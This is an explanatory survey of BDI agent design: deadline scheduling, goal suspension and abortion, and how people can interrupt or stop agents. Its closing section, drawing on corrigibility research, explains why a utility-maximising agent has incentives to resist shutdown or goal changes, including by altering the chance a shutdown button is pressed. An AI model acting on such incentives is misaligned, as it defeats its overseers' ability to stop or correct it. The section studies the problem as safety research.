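AgentSpeak(RT) lets a programmer or user attach a priority and a deadline to an event, and the resulting intention inherits both. The language treats finishing after the deadline as worthless. Each plan also has an estimated running time, which depends on how confident the designer wants to be that the plan will finish within it. If a plan finishes within 20 seconds in 90 per cent of cases, for example, the agent allows 20 seconds at 90 per cent confidence. Greater confidence means allowing more time for each task, so the agent can schedule fewer tasks.

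In every cycle, the interpreter builds its schedule from scratch. It takes the intentions in order of priority, highest first, and adds each one only if all the intentions in the schedule can still meet their deadlines. It drops any that don't fit. It then runs the remaining intentions in order of deadline, earliest first.

The following example is adapted from one by Vikhorev and colleagues, in which an agent bids at auctions for itself and for its clients. At time 0 it has two tasks:

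| Task | Priority | Time needed | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Client A's bid | 20 | 20 s | 100 s |
| The agent's own bid | 10 | 50 s | 60 s |

Both fit, so the agent works on its own bid from 0 to 50 seconds and plans to make client A's bid from 50 to 70. At 30 seconds, client B asks for a bid that also takes 20 seconds, has a priority of 15 and is due at 65. The agent's own bid still needs 20 seconds. The interpreter rebuilds the schedule as follows:

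| Task considered | Schedule if added | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Client A's bid | A from 30 to 50 | Added |
| Client B's bid | B from 30 to 50, A from 50 to 70 | Added |
| The agent's own bid | Own from 30 to 50, B from 50 to 70, A from 70 to 90 | Dropped, because B would be 5 s late |

The agent's own bid would finish 10 seconds late, at 70 seconds, if it ran after client B's, so the agent drops it and loses 30 seconds of work. If client B's deadline had been 70 seconds instead of 65, all three bids would have met their deadlines.

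Client A's bid has the highest priority but runs last, because priority determines only which tasks get into the schedule. An event without a specified deadline has an infinite one by default, so if a fire alarm has the highest priority and no deadline, the interpreter will always admit it but put it behind every task that has a deadline. The programmer must therefore give each alarm a high priority and a deadline close enough to put it at the front.

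Vikhorev and colleagues prove that the interpreter drops an intention only if the intention can't meet its deadline or conflicts with scheduled intentions of equal or higher priority. They also prove that an intention will finish on time with the specified confidence, but only if the schedule doesn't change, and a newly arrived intention can still displace it. The guarantee also depends on the time estimates, which are hard to make for a plan with subgoals because its running time varies with the subplans the agent chooses.

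### Planning to a deadline

*Real-Time BDI Agents* (Traldi, Bruschetti and colleagues, 2022) applies deadlines both to the agent's goals and to the small tasks that its processor runs. If no suitable plan in the plan library meets a goal's deadline, the agent calls a planner, which produces a new plan with a start time and duration for each action. Before running the plan, the agent checks that the processor has enough capacity for it.

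This check matters because a plan short enough to meet its deadline can still be impossible to run. Traldi and colleagues tested their design in a video game in which robots collect resources. In one case, the planner found a plan in which two robots worked in parallel to reach the goal in 600 time units. But at the fourth step, running both robots' actions at once needed more computing power than the agent had, so it could not schedule the plan.

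In another case, a player added a second robot at time 15, while the first was in the middle of a move. The agent learned of the new robot at time 20, when the move ended, and made a new plan that used both. The delay occurred because the agent responds to outside events only after all currently scheduled tasks have finished. This did no harm in the game, but it is a serious limitation. If one of those tasks took 10 minutes, the agent could take that long to begin deliberating about an alarm. In the formula for reaction time, *p* would then be the time needed to finish everything already scheduled, rather than the length of one action.

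Traldi and colleagues attribute this to their simulator, which was built to run predefined scenarios, not to interact with a player. In a longer version of the paper, they maintain that the design is suitable for real-time systems. This is plausible, since the design repeatedly checks the conditions of running tasks and reports problems to the deliberation layer. But the implementation doesn't demonstrate that an alarm can interrupt a scheduled task.

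The schedule also leaves out the time the agent spends planning and reasoning. Suppose a goal is due in 60 seconds and the planner takes 15 seconds to find a plan that runs for 50. The plan meets the deadline according to the schedule, but the agent will finish 5 seconds late. Traldi and colleagues suggest using a faster planner, even if its plans are less than optimal.

### When low-ranked tasks never run

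Ranking tasks creates a risk of starvation, where a task waits indefinitely because more important ones keep arriving. Vikhorev and colleagues show that starvation can begin before the agent has chosen a plan. If the event function in the original AgentSpeak always selects one type of event first, and events of that type arrive often enough, the interpreter never processes the others. AgentSpeak(RT) avoids this by processing all waiting events in each cycle, but the resulting intentions still compete for time.

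Vikhorev and colleagues show how to estimate which priorities will usually be scheduled. For example, suppose an agent has three kinds of task, each arriving every 100 seconds on average and needing to finish within 100 seconds.

| Priority | Time needed | Time left for lower priorities |
|---|---|---|
| High | 60 s | 40 s |
| Middle | 30 s | 10 s |
| Low | 20 s | – |

The low-priority task needs 20 seconds but only 10 are left, so the agent will usually drop it, though it may occasionally fit the task into a gap between the others. The designer could free up time by speeding up the plans for the more important tasks or reducing how often those tasks arise. Cutting the high-priority task from 60 seconds to 50 would free just enough time, on average.

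A common remedy in computer scheduling is ageing, which raises a task's priority the longer it waits. Suppose a robot ranks dusting at 1 and its other household tasks at up to 5, and every waiting task gains 1 point per hour. A task ranked 5 can go ahead of dusting only if it arrives in the first four hours. After that, dusting stays ahead of any new arrival, so the robot has only a limited number of other tasks to finish before it dusts.

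Ageing needs an upper limit if the agent also handles alarms. If a new fire alarm ranked 10, a dusting task that had waited more than nine hours would outrank it. The designer can reserve the top ranks for alarms, much as PRS put safety handlers first, but a long series of false alarms could then keep every other task waiting. If tasks arrive faster than the agent can do them, ageing gives low-ranked tasks a turn only by making others wait longer.

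The effect of deadlines on starvation depends on how the agent uses them. In Norman and Long's design, a goal's alarm grows more intense as its latest starting time approaches, which is similar to ageing but takes account of when the work is due. AgentSpeak(RT) leaves a task's priority unchanged as its deadline approaches. It drops a low-ranked task that no longer fits in the schedule, so the task fails at a definite time instead of waiting forever. This is useful if the designer makes the agent report the failure, because a person can then do the work or extend the deadline. A low-ranked task without a deadline stays in the schedule but may never reach the front.

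An agent can also neglect its other goals by persisting with one on which it is making little progress. *A Hybrid POMDP-BDI Agent Architecture with Online Stochastic Planning and Plan Caching* (2016), which combines a BDI agent with a method for planning under uncertainty, addresses this by having the agent record how close each current goal is to being satisfied. Once the agent has enough readings for a goal, it removes that goal from its intentions if the average improvement is below a threshold, and considers whichever goal is now most intense. For example, if the last four readings are 0.40, 0.41, 0.41 and 0.42, the average improvement is about 0.007, so an agent with a threshold of 0.01 would switch to another goal.

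The number of readings determines how long the agent waits before giving up. A robot that takes too few might leave a door that was about to open, while one that takes too many might keep waiting when it could be doing more useful work. The rule also assumes that progress is gradual. When the shuttle's PRS agent waited for an astronaut to flip a switch, for instance, nothing improved until the switch moved, so a rule like this could have ended the wait too soon.

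## Suspending, resuming and aborting the interrupted task

When an agent switches to a more urgent task, it also has to deal with the one it interrupted. The cleaning robot left its kitchen intention unchanged, so after charging it would have tried to sweep the second row while still at the dock, with its brush off. Deleting the intention would have avoided this but left the kitchen half swept.

Deletion causes more trouble when a task involves other people. *Suspending and Resuming Tasks in BDI Agents* (Thangarajah, Harland and colleagues, 2008) gives the example of Alice, an office worker who asks her software assistant, CALO, to book travel to a conference. CALO has obtained authorisation for the trip and is working on two sub-tasks in parallel. It is waiting for quotes it requested from the travel office, and it is entering Alice's details in a web session to register her for the conference.

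If the travel money runs out at this point and CALO deletes the goal, the travel office will keep looking for quotes that nobody needs, and the registration will be half complete. Deleting the goal earlier, while the authorisation was pending, could also have held up Alice's next trip, because her company doesn't accept a second application while one is pending.

Harland, Morley and colleagues, who devised this example, worked out how to handle such cases in a series of papers. In *Aborting, suspending, and resuming goals and plans in BDI agents* (2015), they distinguish three ways of stopping a task. An agent that drops a task stops working on it and does nothing more. An agent that aborts a task ends it for good, but first runs a clean-up procedure if there is one. An agent that suspends a task may also clean up, but keeps the task so it can resume it later. Dropping is suitable when a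 task has succeeded or become irrelevant, or when an emergency leaves no time for cleaning up.

### The life cycle of a goal

*An operational semantics for the goal life-cycle in BDI agents* (Harland, Morley and colleagues, 2014) sets out what an agent may do with a goal at each stage. It covers achievement goals, such as examining a rock, and maintenance goals, such as keeping a rover's battery above 10 per cent.

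| State | What the agent is doing about the goal | Permitted moves |
|---|---|---|
| Pending | Considering it, with no plan running | Active (achievement goals), Monitoring (maintenance goals), Suspended, end |
| Monitoring | Checking that a maintenance condition still holds | Active (if the condition fails or soon will), Suspended, end |
| Active | Choosing or running a plan | Monitoring (maintenance goals, after a successful repair), Suspended, Aborting, end |
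| Suspended | Keeping the goal without working on it | Pending, Active, Monitoring (maintenance goals), Aborting, end |
| Aborting | Running the clean-up | End (when the clean-up is complete) |

If the agent aborts a goal that is Pending or Monitoring, the goal ends immediately, because no plan has started and there is nothing to clean up. Once a goal is in the Aborting state, the agent can no longer suspend or resume it.

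The agent makes any due changes of state before it runs another step of any plan. This would help the cleaning robot, which could otherwise keep sweeping with a low battery while its charging intention waited for a plan. A rule that suspended every cleaning goal as soon as the charging goal became active would prevent the robot from sweeping during the wait.

Harland and colleagues use rules like this for a simplified version of NASA's Curiosity rover. The rover suspends its experiments when it needs to charge its battery. Shortly before dusk it has to return to base, so it aborts the experiments, and the abort method records the information gathered so far. Suspending a goal also suspends its subgoals, so if the rover suspends an experiment, it also suspends the subgoal of collecting a sample. Suspending the subgoal does not suspend the experiment.

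*Operational Behaviour for Executing, Suspending, and Aborting Goals in BDI Agent Systems*, by Thangarajah, Harland and colleagues, describes an earlier version of the life cycle that divides the Active and Suspended states into smaller stages. In this version, the agent cannot apply any other command to a goal while it is running that goal's abort methods. Programmers should keep these methods short, because a ten-minute clean-up stops the agent from doing anything else with the goal for ten minutes.

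### Suspending from the top down

The 2008 procedure begins by pausing the task and all its active sub-tasks, so that none of them takes another step while the agent works out what to do with each one. Otherwise CALO might submit Alice's registration while it was still telling the travel office that the trip was on hold. The agent then suspends the task properly, starting at the top:

1. It marks the goal as suspended.
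2. It attaches a reconsideration condition, which specifies when to look at the goal again. For Alice's trip, this could be an increase in funding.
3. If a plan for the goal is under way, it runs the plan's suspend method, if the programmer has written one.
4. It suspends the plan's current steps. It treats each subgoal in the same way as the main goal, lets any single action finish, and switches off any wait.

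The reconsideration condition goes only on the task at the top. If the agent has not yet chosen a plan for the goal, it can stop after the second step.

The suspend method lets the programmer choose what suits each plan. The method for getting quotes notifies the travel office that the trip is on hold. For the registration plan, CALO could abort the work if it would be easy to redo, or let it finish if it is quick and uses no resources. The agent suspends a parent before its sub-tasks because the parent's method may abort them all, which would make suspending each one first pointless.

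Thangarajah and colleagues also express the procedure in CAN, a formal language that captures the common features of several BDI platforms. They translate each plan into a longer one in which every step waits until its task is free to run. Three markers among the agent's beliefs control this:

- "Held" goes on the task that the agent wants to suspend. It pauses that task and all the sub-tasks below it.
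- "Suspended" shows that the agent has run a task's suspend method.
- "Allowed to finish" exempts a sub-task from its parent's pause.

A task can take a step only if it is neither paused nor marked "suspended". For Alice's trip, the markers change as follows:

| Change | Effect |
|---|---|
| CALO marks the trip "held" | All work on the trip pauses |
| CALO marks the trip "suspended" | The suspend methods for the quotes and the registration can run, so CALO tells the travel office to wait |
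| CALO marks both sub-tasks "suspended" | CALO can suspend the entry of Alice's details, which is part of the registration |
| CALO removes "held" from the trip | Nothing restarts yet, because every task is still marked "suspended" |
| CALO removes "suspended" from the trip | The resume methods for the quotes and the registration can run, so CALO informs the travel office and reopens the web session |
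| CALO removes "suspended" from both sub-tasks, then from the entry of details | CALO waits for the quotes again and continues entering Alice's details |

If there were only one marker, removing it would restart everything at once, and CALO might try to enter Alice's details before reopening the web session. The separate "suspended" marker keeps each sub-task waiting until the resume methods above it have finished.

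Suppose CALO has nearly finished entering the details when the suspension begins. The registration plan's suspend method can mark this sub-task "allowed to finish". It must do this before CALO marks the registration "suspended", because the second marker would start suspending the sub-task. CALO then finishes entering the details but does not submit the invoice, which is the plan's next step. When the registration resumes, its resume method should remove the "allowed to finish" marker, which would otherwise also exempt the sub-task from a later suspension.

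### Resuming in a changed world

When a suspended task's reconsideration condition is met, the agent looks at the task again but does not have to resume it. In the 2008 example, Alice also asks CALO to buy a laptop, but her budget will not cover both the laptop and the trip. CALO suspends the purchase until more money arrives. By then, another task may need the money more, or Alice may no longer want the laptop.

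Thangarajah, Harland and colleagues, in *On the Life-Cycle of BDI Agent Goals*, give a similar example with robots searching for survivors of an air crash. A robot called Alpha has suspended its search to help another robot carry a survivor to the base. When they arrive, Alpha could resume its search, but it has only 30 minutes of battery life left. Reaching the search area would take at least 15 minutes, so Alpha recharges first.

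In the 2008 procedure, an agent that decides to resume a task continues by default from where it stopped. Before continuing each plan, it checks the plan's in-condition, which must hold for as long as the plan is running. If the in-condition is false, the agent aborts the plan and looks for another way to achieve the same goal. It does not recheck the plan's context, which only has to hold when the agent selects the plan.

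The default can make a goal fail unnecessarily. Suppose the plan for entering Alice's details has the in-condition that a web session is active, and the session times out during the suspension. CALO would abort the plan and look for another. It has no other plan, so the goal of entering her details would fail. A resume method can prevent this by opening a new session and restarting the plan.

The cleaning robot needs a resume method too. If the method drives the robot back to the kitchen and turns on the brush, the robot can safely continue with the second row.

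Under the formal rules of the 2014 life cycle, by contrast, an agent that reactivates an achievement goal discards the stored plan and selects one afresh. The new plan suits the current situation, but the agent may repeat work. The robot might sweep the first row again, which only wastes time, but an agent that repeated a payment could do real harm. Programmers should make such steps safe to repeat or have the plan check whether the agent has already done them.

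The two papers also differ on what to do with a goal that has no applicable plan. In the 2008 example, CALO can get travel authorisation only from a particular member of staff, who may be on holiday. Thangarajah and colleagues suggest suspending the goal if the agent expects a plan to become applicable. Harland and colleagues (2014) prefer to drop such goals, because the agent might otherwise accumulate many suspended ones. Suspension seems better for a holiday with a known end date, as long as the agent does not also suspend every hopeless goal.

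### What Jadex, JAM and Jason provide

In 2008 Thangarajah and colleagues compared their procedure with those of several existing systems, including the BDI platforms Jadex, JAM and Jason.

| | Jadex | JAM | Jason |
|---|---|---|---|
| What suspends a goal | The goal's context becomes false | A more important goal becomes applicable | The programmer's `.suspend` command |
| What happens to its plans | Jadex ends them | JAM keeps their place | Jason keeps their place |
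| How the goal resumes | Once the context is true again, the agent can decide to pursue the goal | JAM rechecks the context, then continues the goal or drops it as failed | The programmer's `.resume` command |

Suppose the cleaning goal in Jadex has a context condition that the battery is not low. When the battery runs low, Jadex ends the sweeping plan. After charging, the robot has to start a new plan, so it may sweep the first row twice. However, the new plan can begin by driving to the kitchen.

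In JAM or Jason, the robot would continue with the second row while still at the dock, unless the programmer had prevented it. JAM's context check helps only if the context includes the robot's location. Even then, the robot would drop the kitchen goal instead of driving back.

In 2015 Harland and colleagues compared six platforms, including Jason and Jadex, and found that none of them let the programmer attach a suspend or resume method to a plan. Programmers could still write the same steps themselves, but they had to make sure the agent ran them at the right time and in the right order.

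### Aborting a task is different from failing at it

An agent suspends a task from the top down but cleans up an aborted one from the bottom up. In Thangarajah, Harland and colleagues (2007), in *Aborting Tasks in BDI Agents*, CALO is helping Alice to submit a paper to a conference. It has reserved a paper number in the company's records and has asked her manager to clear the paper for publication. It is also keeping track of her writing. Alice then finds that she cannot attend and tells CALO to abort the submission. CALO proceeds as follows:

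1. It passes the abort down from the submission to the clearance and writing sub-tasks.
2. It cancels the clearance request and drops the clearance sub-task.
3. It drops the writing sub-task, which needs no clean-up.
4. It cancels the paper number and drops the submission.

If CALO dropped the submission plan first, it would also drop the sub-tasks' abort methods before they had finished. The manager might then keep considering a paper that Alice had abandoned.

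An abort method cleans up by taking new actions that leave matters in a stable state and, where possible, free resources. It can't always undo what the task has done, since the manager may already have read the abstract and CALO can't reverse that. Thangarajah and colleagues attach these methods to whole plans because attaching one to every action would take more computation. Each method therefore has to allow for how far its plan has got. If CALO has not yet sent the clearance request, for example, there is nothing to cancel.

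When a step or sub-plan fails, the failure may spread to the plans above it. The agent still needs the result, so it makes sense to try again. An abort follows a decision that the agent no longer needs the result. If the agent treats an order to stop as a failure, it may start the work again.

Suppose CALO responds to Alice's decision by making the clearance plan fail. The manager has neither approved nor refused the paper, so the goal of getting clearance is still open. In CAN, an agent that has run out of plans for an open goal starts again. CALO would therefore send the manager a second request for a paper that Alice has given up. To prevent this, the agent has to abort the goal as well as the plan, and must not try other plans for it.

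Sometimes the agent should abort the plan but keep the goal. In the 2015 version of the example, Alice is promoted while CALO is waiting for clearance, and people at her new level do not need their manager's approval. CALO cancels the request and achieves the goal by registering a clearance form instead.

Jason treats an abort as a kind of failure. A programmer can force a goal to fail, and can write a clean-up plan that runs when a goal fails. By default, Jason does not retry a failed goal, so a forced failure ends the work. The programmer can make the clean-up plan retry the goal, which is useful after a real failure, but the agent then needs some way to tell a real failure from a deliberate abort.

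The failure of one sub-task can also be a reason to abort another. If Alice discovers a fatal flaw in her results, the writing sub-task fails and CALO no longer needs clearance for the paper. Under the 2007 rules, CALO then aborts the clearance sub-task and cancels the request. The 2015 paper leaves this to future work.

### What the combined rules still assume

The 2008 procedure assumes that single actions always finish, and that suspend and resume methods never fail or need to be suspended themselves. Its formal rules leave out aborting, reconsideration conditions and the check on in-conditions.

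The 2015 paper combines suspending, resuming and aborting in one set of formal rules, so an agent can now abort a task it has already suspended. If Alice puts her paper on hold and later gives it up, CALO cancels the clearance request when it suspends the task, then runs the same cancellation again when it aborts the task. The second cancellation is redundant, so programmers should make sure that clean-up methods can safely run twice.

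The combined rules also make the agent abort a plan as soon as its in-condition becomes false, even if the plan is suspended. Harland and colleagues intend that a resume method can repair a plan whose in-condition no longer holds, but under their formal rules the agent aborts the plan before the method can run. If Alice's web session timed out during the suspension, CALO would abort the plan and never run the method that opens a new session. Similarly, if the sweeping plan had the in-condition that the robot is in the kitchen, the robot would abort the plan as soon as it left for the dock. A programmer using these rules should not put anything in the in-condition that the resume method can restore.

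The 2015 rules keep the main assumptions that single actions must finish and that suspend, resume and abort methods must never fail. Harland and colleagues also assume that these methods always terminate, and leave reconsideration conditions to future work.

Clean-up methods can fail in practice. When one does, the agent stops running it, unless the programmer has provided a better way to handle the failure. A method that never ends could be worse, because the agent cleans up sub-tasks first and would not start cleaning up the parent task until the stuck method had finished. For instance, if CALO waited forever for the manager to confirm the cancellation, it would never cancel the paper number.

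Harland and colleagues tested the rules with a prototype of about 1,100 lines of code, which ran five scenarios based on Alice's paper. They did not prove that the rules have the intended properties. Their reported run for suspending and resuming the paper does not entirely match their definitions. CALO cancels the paper number during the suspension, although only an abort should do that. When the task resumes, CALO does not send the clearance request again, so in practice it could wait for a reply to a request it had cancelled. The scenarios illustrate how the rules are supposed to work but are weak evidence that an agent would follow the rules correctly.

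### Actions that take time

The assumption that single actions finish is reasonable for a short action such as sending a message, but much less so for a robot's ten-minute drive or a spacecraft's change of orbit, which the agent may need to stop partway.

In *Actions with Durations and Failures in BDI Languages*, Dennis and Fisher encountered this problem in a simulation of a spacecraft exploring asteroids. One action only started the manoeuvre. The intention then waited until the spacecraft was in position, so the agent could deal with a faulty thruster in the meantime. But the programmers had to write separate plans to recognise that a manoeuvre had become impossible, drop the goal and tell the control systems to stop.

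They propose making this part of the action itself. Each long action has a success condition, a failure condition and, if necessary, an abort condition. After starting the action, the agent suspends the goal and works on other things until one of the conditions becomes true:

| Condition | What it means | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|
| Success | The action has finished and worked | Continues with the next step of the plan |
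| Failure | The action has finished but did not work | Returns the goal to Pending and reconsiders it |
| Abort | The action is still running but should stop | Runs a matching stop action, then looks for a new plan |

In one example, a wheeled robot tries to drive from (0, 1) to (0, 2), but its damaged motors make it follow a curve. At one reading it is at (0.5, 1.5), about 0.71 units from its target. At the next it is at (0.6, 1.6), about 0.72 units away. The abort condition is that the robot is getting further from its target, so the agent stops the motors and looks for another way to reach (0, 2).

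Looking for a new plan makes sense here because the robot still needs to get to the same place. If the owner had told the robot to stay where it was, stopping the action would not be enough, because the agent would go on to plan another route. Dennis and Fisher note that the programmer can add a rule that aborts the whole goal once the action has stopped.

A stop action also takes time and can fail, so the programmer can give it a time limit. In the example, at 5.6 seconds the agent orders the motors to stop and allows them half a second. If they are still running at 6.1 seconds, the agent records that the stop has failed and returns the goal to Pending. A series of such records could help the agent recognise that a part is wearing out.

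Dennis and Fisher had not yet implemented these rules, and the rules do not by themselves make the robot safe. When the stop fails, the agent believes that its motors are still running, but the rules only make it reconsider how, or whether, to reach (0, 2). The designer has to supply another way to stop the robot, such as cutting the power to the motors.

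## Letting a person redirect or stop the agent

When an agent's own stop action fails, a person may have to step in. People also want to intervene when nothing has failed, because they have changed their minds or can see something the agent can't. If the owner of the cleaning robot sees it heading for a flight of stairs, the owner can send it an ordinary message, give it a goal that outranks its others, trigger a metalevel plan that edits its intentions, or shut off its program or power from outside.

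| Where the command acts | What must work inside the agent | What it leaves behind |
|---|---|---|
| An ordinary message | The agent must read the message, accept the sender, select the resulting event, and have a plan that stops the task | Whatever that plan leaves, with other tasks still running |
| A high-priority goal | The same, and the selection functions must put the new goal first | The old task, still among the intentions and ready to continue |
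| A metalevel plan that edits intentions | The interpreter must run the plan, and the clean-up methods must finish | Suspended or aborted tasks, and beliefs that are still up to date |
| The program or the power | Nothing | Half-finished actions, no clean-up, and other agents that don't know about the stop |

A high-priority goal may end sooner than the owner expects. If the goal is to be stationary, the robot achieves it as soon as the wheels stop. The intention function then returns to the old task, and the robot drives on towards the stairs. The programmer could make the stop plan wait for a release order, but in AgentSpeak the intention function can choose a cleaning task during the wait. To keep the robot still, a metalevel plan has to suspend or abort the other intentions. Cleaning up intentions takes time, so the plan should stop the motors before it changes them.

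Shutting off the agent from outside works even if the interpreter has crashed. But killing the program may not stop a robot's wheels, because a motor controller can go on applying the last speed it received. The designer can prevent this by making the controller stop the motors when it no longer receives commands. Cutting the power also stops the motors, but a robot arm may then drop what it is holding. When the agent restarts, it has lost its intentions unless it saved them, and it may begin the same task again because its program starts with that goal. It therefore makes sense to send the agent a stop command first and cut the power if the robot hasn't stopped within a fixed time.

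### How AgentSpeak handles an order

Vieira and colleagues define nine kinds of message for AgentSpeak. An "achieve" message asks the receiver to adopt a goal, and an "unachieve" message asks it to drop one. The interpreter handles them as follows:

1. A message function, which the programmer supplies, selects one message from the inbox.
2. A second function tests whether the message is socially acceptable, given the sender, the kind of message and its content.
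3. If the message fails the test, the interpreter deletes it and moves on.
4. If an "achieve" message passes, the interpreter adds an event for the new goal, such as `+!clean(hall)`.
5. If an "unachieve" message passes, it adds an event for dropping the goal, such as `-!clean(hall)`.

Accepting an order to drop a goal creates an event that starts a new intention. The agent's existing intentions stay in place unless the plan for that event drops the goal. The formal rules have no operation for dropping a goal, although Jason does. If the programmer hasn't written a plan for `-!clean(hall)`, the robot accepts the owner's message and goes on cleaning. An order to adopt a goal also depends on the plan library, because the plan for the new goal may drop it or have the agent tell the sender that it can't take the goal on.

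The test of the sender can be too strict or too loose. If the robot obeys only its owner, a visitor can't stop it from running into a child, but if it obeys everyone, a stranger can send it anywhere. The test takes account of the kind of message, so a programmer can let more people stop the robot than start it. This arrangement suits a cleaning robot, but it could be dangerous for an agent in the middle of a valve procedure. Under the formal rules, a rejected sender receives no reply, so a person who gets no answer should assume that the order has failed.

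Other messages can add plans to the agent's library or delete them. Deleting a plan prevents the agent from choosing it in future, but does not stop a task that is already using it, because each intention contains its own copy of the plan. If the owner deletes the plan for cleaning the hall while the robot is cleaning it, the robot will still finish.

### How long a stop message can wait

Suppose a stop message arrives when 12 events are waiting. The interpreter handles one event per cycle, oldest first, and each cycle ends with a step that takes up to one second. If the message arrives just after a step has begun, it can wait up to one second for that step and 12 more for the events ahead of it, or 13 seconds in total. If the interpreter handles stop messages before other events, the message waits at most one second, for the current step to finish. A robot moving at half a metre per second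 travels 6.5 metres in 13 seconds and half a metre in one.

A stop order needs priority in more than one place to be handled ahead of other messages. If the inbox also holds five other messages that will each produce an event, the stop order may be delayed at both the message function and the event function, because each takes the oldest item first unless the programmer has programmed it to favour stop orders.

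| Functions that favour stop orders | Longest wait before the agent selects the stop event |
|---|---|
| Neither | 18 s |
| Message function only | 13 s |
| Event function only | 6 s |
| Both | 1 s |

The intention function can add to the delay. With round-robin selection and nine other intentions, the stop plan may wait another nine seconds to take its first step. If that step is a subgoal, it becomes a new event and may have to queue again. The stop plan should therefore begin with a direct action, such as stopping the motors, and the intention function should favour it too. Even then, a robot that works near people needs a faster stop that bypasses the interpreter.

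### Directing agents by policy

A supervisor with many agents can't send a message about every decision. In *Directing Agent Communities*, Myers and Morley (2001) let the supervisor state general rules in advance and change them as the work proceeds. They tested the idea in TIGER, a system built on PRS in which agents control simulated trucks and helicopters after a hurricane. Each agent works on at most one task at a time and may act without asking unless a rule requires otherwise.

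The framework has three kinds of rule for individual agents:

- A permission requirement makes the agent ask before it does certain things, such as abandoning a survey task with a priority above 3.
- A consultation requirement leaves a particular choice to the supervisor, such as where to put a staging base.
- A strategy preference recommends how to do a task, such as contacting aid organisations before sending vehicles to certain towns.

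To apply these rules, the agent needs a description of what each plan involves. Programmers provide this by labelling plans with features such as "abandon" or "postpone". A rule can refer to every plan with a given feature, and it can also depend on the agent's current beliefs, goals and intentions.

In TIGER, metalevel plans enforce the permission requirements. The agent ranks its applicable plans as usual and checks the best one against the rules. If the plan needs permission, the agent asks the supervisor. If the supervisor refuses, the agent checks the next plan, and so on until it finds one it may use or runs out of plans. The designer has to decide what the agent should do if the supervisor doesn't answer.

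These rules apply when the agent chooses a plan, so they don't stop a plan that is already running. A new rule can affect how the agent handles that plan's later subgoals, but the supervisor still needs a separate command to stop the plan. The agent also still chooses only among plans it already has. Myers and Morley considered letting supervisors define new behaviour while the agents were running, but warned that this could create incorrect or dangerous plans.

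Strategy preferences can leave the agent with no plan when it uses them as a filter, as Myers and Morley (2002) explain in *Resolving Conflicts in Agent Guidance*. Suppose one such rule requires an immediate response to any medical emergency involving more than five people, but the agent's truck is busy with a survey. The plan for an immediate response needs a free truck, so it isn't applicable. The filter removes the plans for queueing or ignoring the emergency because they break the rule, so the agent does nothing.

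Myers and Morley's solution lets the agent combine the response with another plan that frees the truck by pausing or ending the survey. The agent then scores each option by adding the weights of the rules it satisfies and subtracting the weights of those it violates. For example, if the rule about emergencies has a weight of 5 and a rule against ending surveys early has a weight of 3, an option that satisfies the first and violates the second scores 2.

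| Option | Emergency rule | Survey rule | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause the survey and respond | +5 | +3 | 8 |
| End the survey and respond | +5 | −3 | 2 |
| Queue the emergency | −5 | +3 | −2 |
| Ignore the emergency | −5 | +3 | −2 |

The agent pauses the survey using a plan that includes any clean-up. For example, a truck that had already collected supplies might have to leave them at a local depot for another agent to deliver. Myers and Morley wrote these plans by hand, which was manageable because each task had fewer than five sub-tasks and didn't affect other tasks.

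TIGER considers interrupting a task only if the new one has at least equal priority, a current rule recommends the change, and the old task isn't nearly finished. These limits are sensible for surveys, but a stop order should not have to meet them. If a truck is about to drive onto an unsafe bridge, the last part of its task is what the supervisor wants to prevent. The scoring also misses conflicts that emerge later, such as two recommended plans that end up waiting for each other.

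Later BDI designs have made such rules part of the agent's reasoning. In *APIA* (2021), for instance, agents check whether their actions comply with policies about what they may and must do.

### Why an accepted order can still fail

An agent can accept a stop order and still keep working, for example when it is running a plan that other plans can't interrupt. Jason lets programmers mark a plan as atomic, so that once the agent selects it, no other intention runs until it finishes. This protects data that several tasks share, but an atomic plan with twenty one-second steps can delay a stop for 20 seconds. Until the plan ends, the robot appears to ignore the order, although its records show a stop intention that hasn't taken a step. Programmers should keep atomic plans short and leave movement out of them.

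If the agent gives up a task but the clean-up never ends, the task stays in the Aborting state and other tasks can't use the resources it holds. A person who orders a stop can't rely on Thangarajah and colleagues' assumption that clean-up always finishes, so each clean-up needs a time limit and a simpler fallback, such as switching off the equipment and reporting what remains undone.

The agent may also drop a goal and immediately adopt it again. Archibald, Calder and colleagues (2021), in *Observable and Attention-Directing BDI Agents for Human-Autonomy Teaming*, use standing rules that give an agent a task whenever it holds a certain belief. In their example, a drone that has parked itself after an engine fault adopts the task of sending its coordinates to a person. They explain that the drone adopts the task only if it has not done so before, but the formal rule checks only its current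 intentions. The rule can therefore create the task again if the person cancels it while the drone is still parked. To prevent this, the stop command must also disable the rule or record a belief that blocks it.

Archibald and colleagues also make the agent's tasks easier to follow. In the original version of CAN, a task disappears from the agent's intentions whether it has succeeded or failed. Their version labels each task as pending, active, successful or failed, and estimates its progress from the number of steps completed. A person who sees that a survey is 75 per cent complete might let it finish. But the estimate treats all steps as equally long, and the labels don't distinguish a task that someone has stopped from one that has failed.

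Stopping an agent doesn't stop the work it has given to others. Vieira and colleagues describe a team of firefighting robots in which a helicopter reports where the fire is spreading and a commander sends the nearest robot there. If a person stops the commander, the robot it has just sent will continue towards the fire. To prevent this, the commander's stop plan has to send that robot an "unachieve" message, which the robot must accept and have a plan for. If the robot has passed on part of the work, it must also cancel that. If the person cuts the commander's power instead, the commander can't cancel anything. Other robots may also be waiting for its answers, and those tasks will stay suspended unless their programmers have set a time limit.

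### Having no reason to avoid being stopped

None of these agents is trying to avoid the order. In *The Off Switch*, Hadfield-Menell distinguishes such "ordinary" engineering problems from an "extraordinary" one, in which the agent acts to prevent its own shutdown.

In *Corrigibility*, Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) explain why this might happen. They consider an agent that gives every outcome a numerical value, called its utility, and chooses the action with the highest expected utility. For almost any goal, the agent can achieve more if it keeps running, so it has a reason to prevent people from stopping it, even if it has no fear of being switched off. It also has a reason to prevent them from changing its goal, because it would then do less to achieve its current one. Soares and colleagues call an agent corrigible if it cooperates with correction despite these incentives.

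"Corrigibility" (Soares et al., 2015) studies a simple case in which programmers can press a button to shut an agent down. The agent should shut down when they press it, and should make sure that any agents it builds do too. It should not prevent the button from being pressed or cause it to be pressed. Until the programmers press it, the agent should do its normal work.

An obvious approach is to reward the agent for shutting down when someone presses the button, but the size of the reward is hard to choose. Suppose the agent's normal work is worth 10, and there is a 50 per cent chance that someone will press the button. The agent can lower that chance to 10 per cent or raise it to 90 per cent, but either action reduces the value of its work by 1. The table gives the expected utility of each choice.

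| Reward for shutting down | Leave the button alone | Make pressing unlikely | Make pressing likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 7 | 8.5 | 4.5 |
| 10 | 10 | 9.1 | 9.9 |
| 20 | 15 | 10.1 | 18.9 |

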